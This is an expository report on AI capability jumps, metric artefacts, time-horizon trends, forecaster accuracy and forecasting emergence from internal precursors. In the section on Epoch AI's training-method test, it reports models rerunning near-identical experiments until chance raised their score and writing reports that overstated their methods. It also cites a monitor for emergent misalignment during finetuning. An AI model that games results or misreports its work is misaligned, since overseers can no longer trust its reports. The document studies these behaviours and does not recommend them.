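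As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A graph with one run per size could look sharp or smooth, depending on which runs it included.

Luck can determine whether a researcher sees a jump. Suppose that every training run scores either 0 or 100%, and that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises in even steps, but a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing scores jump once from 0 to 100% and never fall. That jump could come at any of the three larger sizes. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, and an 8% chance that all four get the same result.

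Zhao and colleagues also scored each sum by the model's prediction error on its worst digit, a measure with no threshold. The results still had two peaks, so the two groups are not an artefact of strict marking.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers used two existing Qwen models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained each model further from 80 such starting points. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 10% exam questions, the half-billion-parameter models split into one group that scored close to zero and another that scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the first group had not learned to answer in the right format. With at least 20% exam questions, all 80 runs of this smaller model scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter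 models all reached that level with only 10% exam questions.

A statistical test for more than one peak confirmed the split in the smaller models' prediction errors on the exam. Their overall error on the training text had a single smooth peak, so a developer who tracked only that number could not have told the two groups apart. But most of each model was identical across the 80 runs, and the groups differed mainly in answer format, so the experiment doesn't show how widely large models trained from scratch would differ in reasoning.

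Depth mattered as well as chance. No single-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and the chance of success stayed essentially zero in models with fewer than three layers. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, though most runs still failed. Beyond that depth, more capacity made success more likely.

In such cases, the useful quantity to forecast is the probability that a run succeeds, which takes several runs at each size to estimate. Averages alone can also hide whether individual models follow a rule consistently. In an experiment on forming English questions, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy because they applied no rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently, so the six-layer average could also be 70%.

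### Telling a new abstraction from a metric effect

A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's mechanisms. The two explanations do make different predictions:

| Check | If the jump comes only from the scoring | If the model has acquired a new reusable part |
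|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same answers by prediction error or partial credit | The gain becomes gradual | The gain often stays sharp |
| Calculate success on the whole task from the reliability of each step | The calculation matches the result | Success is higher than calculated, or reliability itself jumps |
| Test shorter and longer versions of the task | Short versions improve earlier and more gently | Versions that need the new part improve together |
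| Plot each training run separately | Every run improves smoothly on the finer score | Runs jump, often at different times |
| Remove the suspected part, or copy it into an earlier checkpoint | No particular part accounts for the gain | The gain disappears, or arrives early |
| Test other tasks that should need the same part | They improve at unrelated times | They improve at the same time |

The second check takes little work, but researchers seldom do it. Suppose a model's success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 0.5% to 60%, while its reliability on each step rises only from 90% to 92%. At 92% per step, the expected success rate on the whole task is only 1.5%, so fewer mistakes per step can't explain the gain. The model may have found a shorter solution or learned to correct its errors. Researchers have to measure reliability on steps from complete attempts, because a model may do worse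 on a step when it follows 40 others.

For the third check, the formula p^L implies that a model reaches 50% success on five-step tasks when it gets each step right 87% of the time, but needs 98.6% on 50-step tasks. If per-step reliability is rising steadily, the short tasks should improve well before the long ones. If both improve at once, something else has probably changed.

The first four checks can rule out a metric effect or a misleading average, but they can't show that the model has learned an abstraction. In Nam and colleagues' equations, a skill jumps on any reasonable scale and in every run, even though nothing new has formed. Only the last two checks give direct evidence about whether the model has a new part and whether other tasks use it.

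A jump can also fail the first check and still depend on abstractions. In the earlier planning example, the macros caused both the steady fall in the amount of search needed and the sudden success. Someone would have to delete the macros and run the planner again to find that out.

By these standards, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic looks mostly like an effect of scoring, although comparing four model sizes can't show how any one model learned to add. Among the circuits described earlier, induction heads are still the strongest case for a real jump, and the gain that came with them also appears in prediction error.

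## Abrupt gains in leading AI systems and how forecasters did

Researchers could retrain the small networks described so far, delete their circuits and compare hundreds of runs. Outsiders usually get only a release date and a set of test scores for a leading commercial model. They can use the scores to detect changes in the pace of progress, and earlier forecasts to identify which gains were surprising. They can learn much less from the scores about what changed inside the models.

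### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is an average of the professionals' successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and agents usually finish them several times faster.

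A horizon averages over tasks with very different outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon can therefore grow smoothly from model to model even when a new model succeeds every time on a task that the previous one always failed.

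In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. There had been reasonable arguments for much faster growth, in which the horizon might have reached eight hours by August 2025 if developers scaled up reinforcement learning successfully enough. Developers did scale it up, but the horizon reached only about two hours, without any very large jumps along the way.

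The time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model crossing the two-to-30-minute range would seem to leap ahead after a small gain in ability.

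The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

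Time-horizon measurements are least reliable for the newest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the new set still contained relatively few that the latest models couldn't do, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

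### One change of pace, and perhaps a second

Epoch AI's capability index puts models on a common scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For a similar index limited to mathematics, Epoch AI assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

σ(a × (θ − b)),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If θ rises steadily, the chance of answering any one question follows an S-curve, which is steep when a is large. A smooth index is therefore compatible with sudden gains on particular questions, as with the skills hidden beneath a smooth prediction error.

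The index shows a clear change of pace in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it cautions that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also estimates that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning models appeared that September, five months after the index sped up and a month before the horizons did. Both dates come from fitting lines to a few dozen releases at most, so the mismatch may mean nothing, or part of the speed-up may have had a cause that predates reasoning models.

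Epoch AI compared rival curves, mainly by how well each predicted the next six months of data, and the results favoured a break when reasoning models arrived. But on each of the three measures that showed acceleration, several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. The exact shape of this well-established acceleration is therefore still uncertain.

No release since then has stood far above the rest. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder reported that after GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks. New leaders have appeared more often, but with smaller gains over the previous leader.

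A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

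Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but the evidence for a second trend break across the whole field is weaker.

### How a trend forecast works

The simplest way to forecast a time horizon is to assume that it will keep doubling at a fixed rate. If the current horizon is H and it doubles every D days, then after t days it will be

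H × 2^(t/D).

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, D. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. From that starting point, the formula gives about 18 hours for the end of 2026 if D is the historical 210 days, and about 38 hours if D is the 135 days seen during 2025.

Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. Her median for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

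The February reading did not by itself contradict Cotra's forecast, which concerned December. It was also extremely imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the upper end nearly four doublings in two and a half months. Cotra relied partly on simpler evidence. The test included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that a model in December would fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

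### Who underestimated progress

Cotra's experience was typical of forecasters in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, though only slightly.

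Forecasters also erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the first predictions of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that they and others published in April 2025. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was too high, and so was the median forecast in a separate survey. The table combines these results with Todd's.

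| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
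| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 (survey) | 81% |

Todd traces many of his misses to the trend break of 2024. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether progress would continue at the new pace or return to the old one, so he often forecast something halfway between. The new pace continued. He also misinterpreted test scores. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled is a sign of rapid gains to come. His forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. These surprises came from misjudging a trend that was already visible, so a sudden discovery isn't needed to explain them.

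Mathematics surprised people far more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. If the solution holds up, the gain was clearly unforeseen, but a first success of this kind can't show how abruptly the underlying ability developed.

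*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts, though progress was at first slower than it predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026, and at about 75% after more data came in by July. The forecast's accuracy depends partly on which prediction is used for comparison. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had originally published, which contained an error.

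In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the same group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, based on METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring an AI system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

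If METR is right, forecasters who had been more bullish than almost anyone still missed notably. But the 1.7 figure is calculated from a guess, and much of the evidence behind that guess is secret. Their new forecast is no more reliable than that estimate.

### Tests on real work

Benchmarks tend to favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. The Remote Labor Index instead gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

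This is an enormous improvement in 13 months, but it spans several models, and the best one still fails more than half the projects. Scoring each project as a whole also makes the rise look steeper. If a project had 20 independent parts that all had to be right, reliability on each part would only need to rise from 83% to 96% to produce this gain. The scores show rapid progress on commercial work, but not that any model suddenly acquired a new ability.

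Results from other tests on real work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate their 80% time horizons on METR's tasks. He compared these estimates with the horizons that OpenAI and Google had published for their internal research tasks. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. An estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, compared with internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

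Naam discusses the criticism that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose a model's odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, and its 50% horizon is ten hours. Its 80% horizon is then two and a half hours. If 18% of tasks are impossible regardless of length, the 80% horizon shrinks to 15 minutes, while the 50% horizon shrinks only to 6.4 hours. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap between the two horizons.

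It could not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. In the calculation, doubling the model's ability still doubles the 80% horizon if the share of impossible tasks stays the same. Slow growth on real work is therefore the more serious objection, though it rests on a few months of data from one company. METR doesn't claim that its horizons apply to everyday work, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

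### Competing explanations

No curve can separate the possible causes of the 2024 trend break, because they occurred at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers let models use more computation when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning and began training models to write out their reasoning.

The areas where progress sped up are better evidence about whether a learned abstraction was the cause. An abstraction useful enough to raise overall capability should also help with unfamiliar tasks, but Epoch AI saw no acceleration on its set of unusual programming tasks. In METR's November tests, models showed a similar weakness on tasks that need judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern fits heavy training on tasks with checkable answers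 better than it fits a general discovery, although it doesn't rule out abstractions that help only with mathematics or code.

Leading developers also overtook one another quickly, which suggests that their gains had shared causes. If one company's model had discovered an exceptionally useful abstraction during training, its rivals would have had to find the same abstraction within weeks to overtake it. They could more easily have bought similar chips and adopted similar training methods.

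Growing sales pay for some of that extra computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue was growing steadily at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it rose. Similarly, if a developer that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, the record score on a capability index begins to rise faster even though neither developer has changed pace.

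Better data could have similar effects to better training, but developers publish little about what their models learn from. Tools are easier to observe, and they could make long tasks feasible quite suddenly. Cotra notes that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split into smaller pieces. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of almost any size, with some copies acting as managers and others doing the work. A planner gets the same saving from a hierarchy, but here the hierarchy is in the software around the model. Cotra doubts that this approach will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

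AI-assisted research has probably contributed recently. METR (2026) considered the effect of an eightfold increase in the amount of code written at Anthropic. In a standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. More output from researchers also doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because experiments need computing power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

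AI assistance can't explain all of the gains, however. METR thinks other factors also contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, exceeded earlier trends, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details. A human discovery may be an abstraction in the everyday sense and may greatly reduce the cost of training, but the hypothesis here concerns abstractions that a model discovers for itself.

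To isolate the effect of learned abstractions, a developer would need to hold computing power, data, reasoning length and tools fixed and save frequent checkpoints from several training runs. It could then test whether removing one shared part of the network eliminated several abilities that had risen together. No such evidence is public for a leading model. Even METR, which looked unusually closely at Anthropic, studied the pace of progress and the use of AI and did not track parts forming inside a network. There is therefore not enough public evidence to confirm that learned abstractions caused any of the recent accelerations, and the more ordinary causes are enough to explain what has been observed publicly.

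### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, AI systems found an idea that reduces the computation needed to search for a solution to 3-SAT, one of the best-studied problems in computer science. The input is a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables that can be true or false. An example is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices, so the work of trying them all grows exponentially, as it does for a blind planner.

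Better algorithms had reduced the worst case for 3-SAT to about 1.31^n steps, where n is the number of variables. This is far fewer than 2^n, but still exponential, so doubling the number of variables squares the number of steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps.

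OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives another refutation, and an internal Claude model found its central algorithm without human input. The exponent in 2^o(n) grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, so for large enough problems, doubling n no longer has to square the running time.

Researchers had used the hypothesis, or a stronger version that is now also refuted, to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those arguments no longer hold, although the other problems may still be hard. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The result leaves open whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial.

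The practical effect depends on details that the notation omits. Suppose, for illustration, that the new method took 2^(k × n/log₂ n) steps for some constant k. If k were 1, it would solve a 300-variable problem in about 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^35 for the older method, which would make a huge difference on the hardest cases. If k were 5, the new method would overtake the old one only at around 7,000 variables, where both would need more than 2^2,700 steps, too many for either to finish.

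The theoretical breakthrough does not by itself make practical solvers faster. These solvers rarely face the worst case, and they routinely handle industrial problems with huge numbers of variables because those problems are highly structured. Since the 1990s, the leading solvers have also relied on a kind of abstraction. When a line of search ends in a contradiction, the solver derives a new condition that explains the failure and stores it to avoid repeating the failure elsewhere.

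The new algorithm shows that an AI system can discover an idea that reduces the search needed to solve a whole class of problems. It is weaker evidence that such discoveries make AI capabilities jump. The models produced an algorithm that anyone can use, but it would make the models themselves more capable only if their own work depended on solving hard cases of 3-SAT.

### Trying to invent a training method

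A new way to train models would feed back into AI capabilities much more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can find one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access to devise a technique that beat a strong existing method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

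Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its technique slowed training, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique made no real difference. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that overstated how new and useful their methods were.

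Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the original method's result either when Epoch AI gave it the text of the original paper.

The contrast with 3-SAT is partly due to how much computation it takes to test one candidate. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with certainty, so a system can try many ideas that fail. Testing a training method takes a long experiment, and the result varies by chance. If one fair trial took 100 hours of processor time, the whole budget would cover only 30 trials. The comparison is uneven, because the internal Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm may have been stronger than the models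 in Epoch AI's test, which also covered only one human invention.

The failures of the models that knew the method suggest that finding the right idea is not the only obstacle. A model must also implement the method, choose its settings and tell a real improvement from a lucky run. Until models can do these things reliably, a good new idea may produce no visible gain.

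## Forecasting a jump from its precursors

A forecaster can extend a trend in test scores only once the scores have started to rise. While a model fails every attempt at a task, its score is zero whether it will succeed soon or never. But the ability may depend on internal parts or basic skills that form earlier, and a forecaster can measure these precursors. For example, induction heads, which copy earlier text, need the output of a previous-token head, so that head should form before the model starts copying.

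### How to score a warning

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. A false alarm is a warning in a training run where the event never happens, so measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the ability never appears.

A forecast can also give a range of times. A 90% interval is calibrated if such intervals contain the actual time of the event in about 90% of cases. One way to build them is to make forecasts for completed runs and use the errors to set the margin around forecasts for new runs. With 15 completed runs and a target of 90%, the standard formula uses the largest of the 15 errors as the margin. This method guarantees the target coverage only if the new runs are like the old ones.

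A monitor can have few false alarms and still often give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for detecting when further training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Its false-positive rate was 2%. But in the 24 runs with both an alarm and the bad behaviour, the alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same step in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead time was zero.

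### Thirty runs of one small model

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied these measures to copying. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language that often repeated itself. The event to be forecast was a large improvement in predicting repeated sequences, and the warning came when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a fixed strength.

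Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs that formed the head earlier nearly always began copying earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The head formed a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. If copying appeared on day 100 of a run, the warning would come on about day 85.

The model's prediction error during training ranked the runs equally well, but even with the best threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight, its median lead time was only 50 steps, when the jump had already begun. Small early improvements in copying were unrelated to when the jump came.

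The correlation alone doesn't show that forming an induction head earlier causes the model to start copying earlier, because a run that learns quickly might reach many milestones early. The evidence that copying depends on the head comes from previous research on how induction heads work.

Howe used half the runs to set a margin for the forecasts. The resulting intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 other runs. Without the warning, a forecaster could only have given the range seen in earlier runs, which was 1,750 steps wide.

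To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, and the other five had only one layer. None of them triggered the warning.

Publicly available models show the same order of events. Howe checked seven sets of checkpoints from three model families, and the previous-token head never appeared later than copying did. In OLMo-2, the head was present after a billion tokens of training, when the model could not yet copy. These checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual runs, because each configuration has only one run.

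### Blind tests and a trap

Before training any new models, Howe finalized and published the rule, which predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning. On wider models and a language with less repetition, all ten events fell within the predicted interval. With a different artificial language, nine of ten did. The rule gave no false alarms on the six new models that could not learn to copy.

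Howe next tried to make the rule fail. In the original languages, the next word depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying. Howe designed a "trap" language in which the next word also depended on the word before the current one. This made the head useful even without copying, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was impossible.

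A combined signal, which required both the head and a small improvement in copying at the same check, gave no false alarms. In ten runs that learned to copy, it perfectly predicted the order in which they learned, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

The trap especially affects forecasts based on abstractions. An abstraction is reusable, so a model may form it for a purpose unrelated to the ability being forecast. The more uses an abstraction has, the harder it is to predict from its appearance which ability will follow.

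Across all the tests, the properly chosen signal gave no false alarms in 33 runs where copying was impossible. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

#### Why a fixed delay fails

The 975-step delay turned out to depend on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or the batch size (the number of text passages the model sees between adjustments) more than doubled it. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a more stable pattern:

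time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of warning.

The warning typically came 84% of the way to the event. Howe used this to predict that the event would occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the warning time, and tested the prediction at a new learning rate, where all five events fell within that interval. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that was right only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right.

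The proportional rule is also much less precise. A warning at step 5,500 gives an interval from step 6,105 to step 7,480, over four times as wide as the original one. For the original 30 runs, that would be only slightly better than quoting the range of earlier results. The rule is more useful when there are no earlier runs with the same settings.

Nobody knows why the warning comes at 84%, or whether the figure would be similar for other abilities. Howe studied one ability in very small models.

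A change in training can also disable a monitor. Howe tested several forecasting methods on 466 runs of networks that grok. A method that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning with few false alarms, but its lead time collapsed when Howe changed how the networks learned. The method had avoided false alarms by relying on background features of ordinary training, and the change disrupted those features. A simpler signal still gave warnings after the change but was more prone to false alarms.

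### Forecasts from settings and data

Some forecasts are possible before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation for the number of updates to the weights before induction heads begin to form:

updates ≈ 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

B is the batch size and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch, induction heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23% but increases the total text needed by 55%, because each update uses twice as much.

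The predicted and observed amounts of text had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

The training text also determines whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a word recurred in a passage and how often the same word followed it. When 10% of the words were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same word followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When the same word followed 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often words recurred.

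The equation gives the longest possible lead time, but it gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe's precursor helps to forecast the differences between those runs, which were modest in that experiment, where the slowest of the 30 runs took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. The equation also has no term for the learning rate, although Howe's results suggest that the learning rate matters.

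Predicting when a part of a model will form is easier than predicting when the model will use it for a particular task. Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models learned to repeat numbers, a task that relies on copying, at times that varied widely with the random seed. Larger models learned the task earlier, even though size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed.

#### One missing fact

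A jump can also depend on something missing from the training data. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) studied simple networks that learn facts about how objects are related. Each network represents each object as a position and each relation as a step between positions. In these artificial worlds, taking step x and then step y always leads to the same place as taking step z. The networks have to learn this rule from examples.

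Rydel's theory gives a value, λ, for how strongly the facts constrain each combination of positions and steps. In the simplest networks, the error in a combination shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time. If λ is zero, further training on the same facts does not reduce the error.

The theory used only the facts and a network's starting weights to predict when the network would master each of 16 rules. The simplest networks typically took between 4,000 and 21,000 passes through the data, depending on the rule. The median timing error was zero, with checks every 25 passes.

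In another experiment, the training facts left one rule undetermined, and adding a single fact that linked two known relations determined it. After another 2,000 passes, the networks with more than one layer correctly answered every test question that depended on the rule, while identical networks without the extra fact got about 3% right. Before the fact was added, a forecaster could have identified which fact was missing by examining the training data, but would have had no warning from monitoring the network alone.

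*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a theory of emergence should predict both when a jump becomes visible and what hidden progress comes before it. Rydel's theory predicts both, but for networks far simpler than a language model and worlds whose rules Rydel already knew.

### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce, so what a model can do before training should help predict how much it will gain. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces complete correct solutions when sampled many times. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each step when a prompt tells it which step to take and supplies the result of the previous one. Qu scores coverage by the weakest step, because one missing skill can block the whole solution.

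Together, the measurements define three regimes:

- **Amplification.** The model has the skills and already finds some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning should make it succeed more often on the first attempt, with less improvement when it gets many attempts.
- **Composition-limited.** The model has the skills but rarely or never combines them correctly. Reinforcement learning can improve both measures if it finds some successes to reward. Otherwise, the model first needs practice at combining skills.
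- **Acquisition-limited.** The model lacks at least one skill and rarely finds a solution. It should learn the missing skill before reinforcement learning begins.

A fourth result is that a model solves the task but fails the tests of its separate skills, which suggests that the researchers misidentified the skills or tested them badly.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations. Qu gave three small models different kinds of preparation, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their first-attempt success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

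| Preparation | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
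| Both operations, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning both operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised Gemma to 48% but did not improve the two Qwen models.

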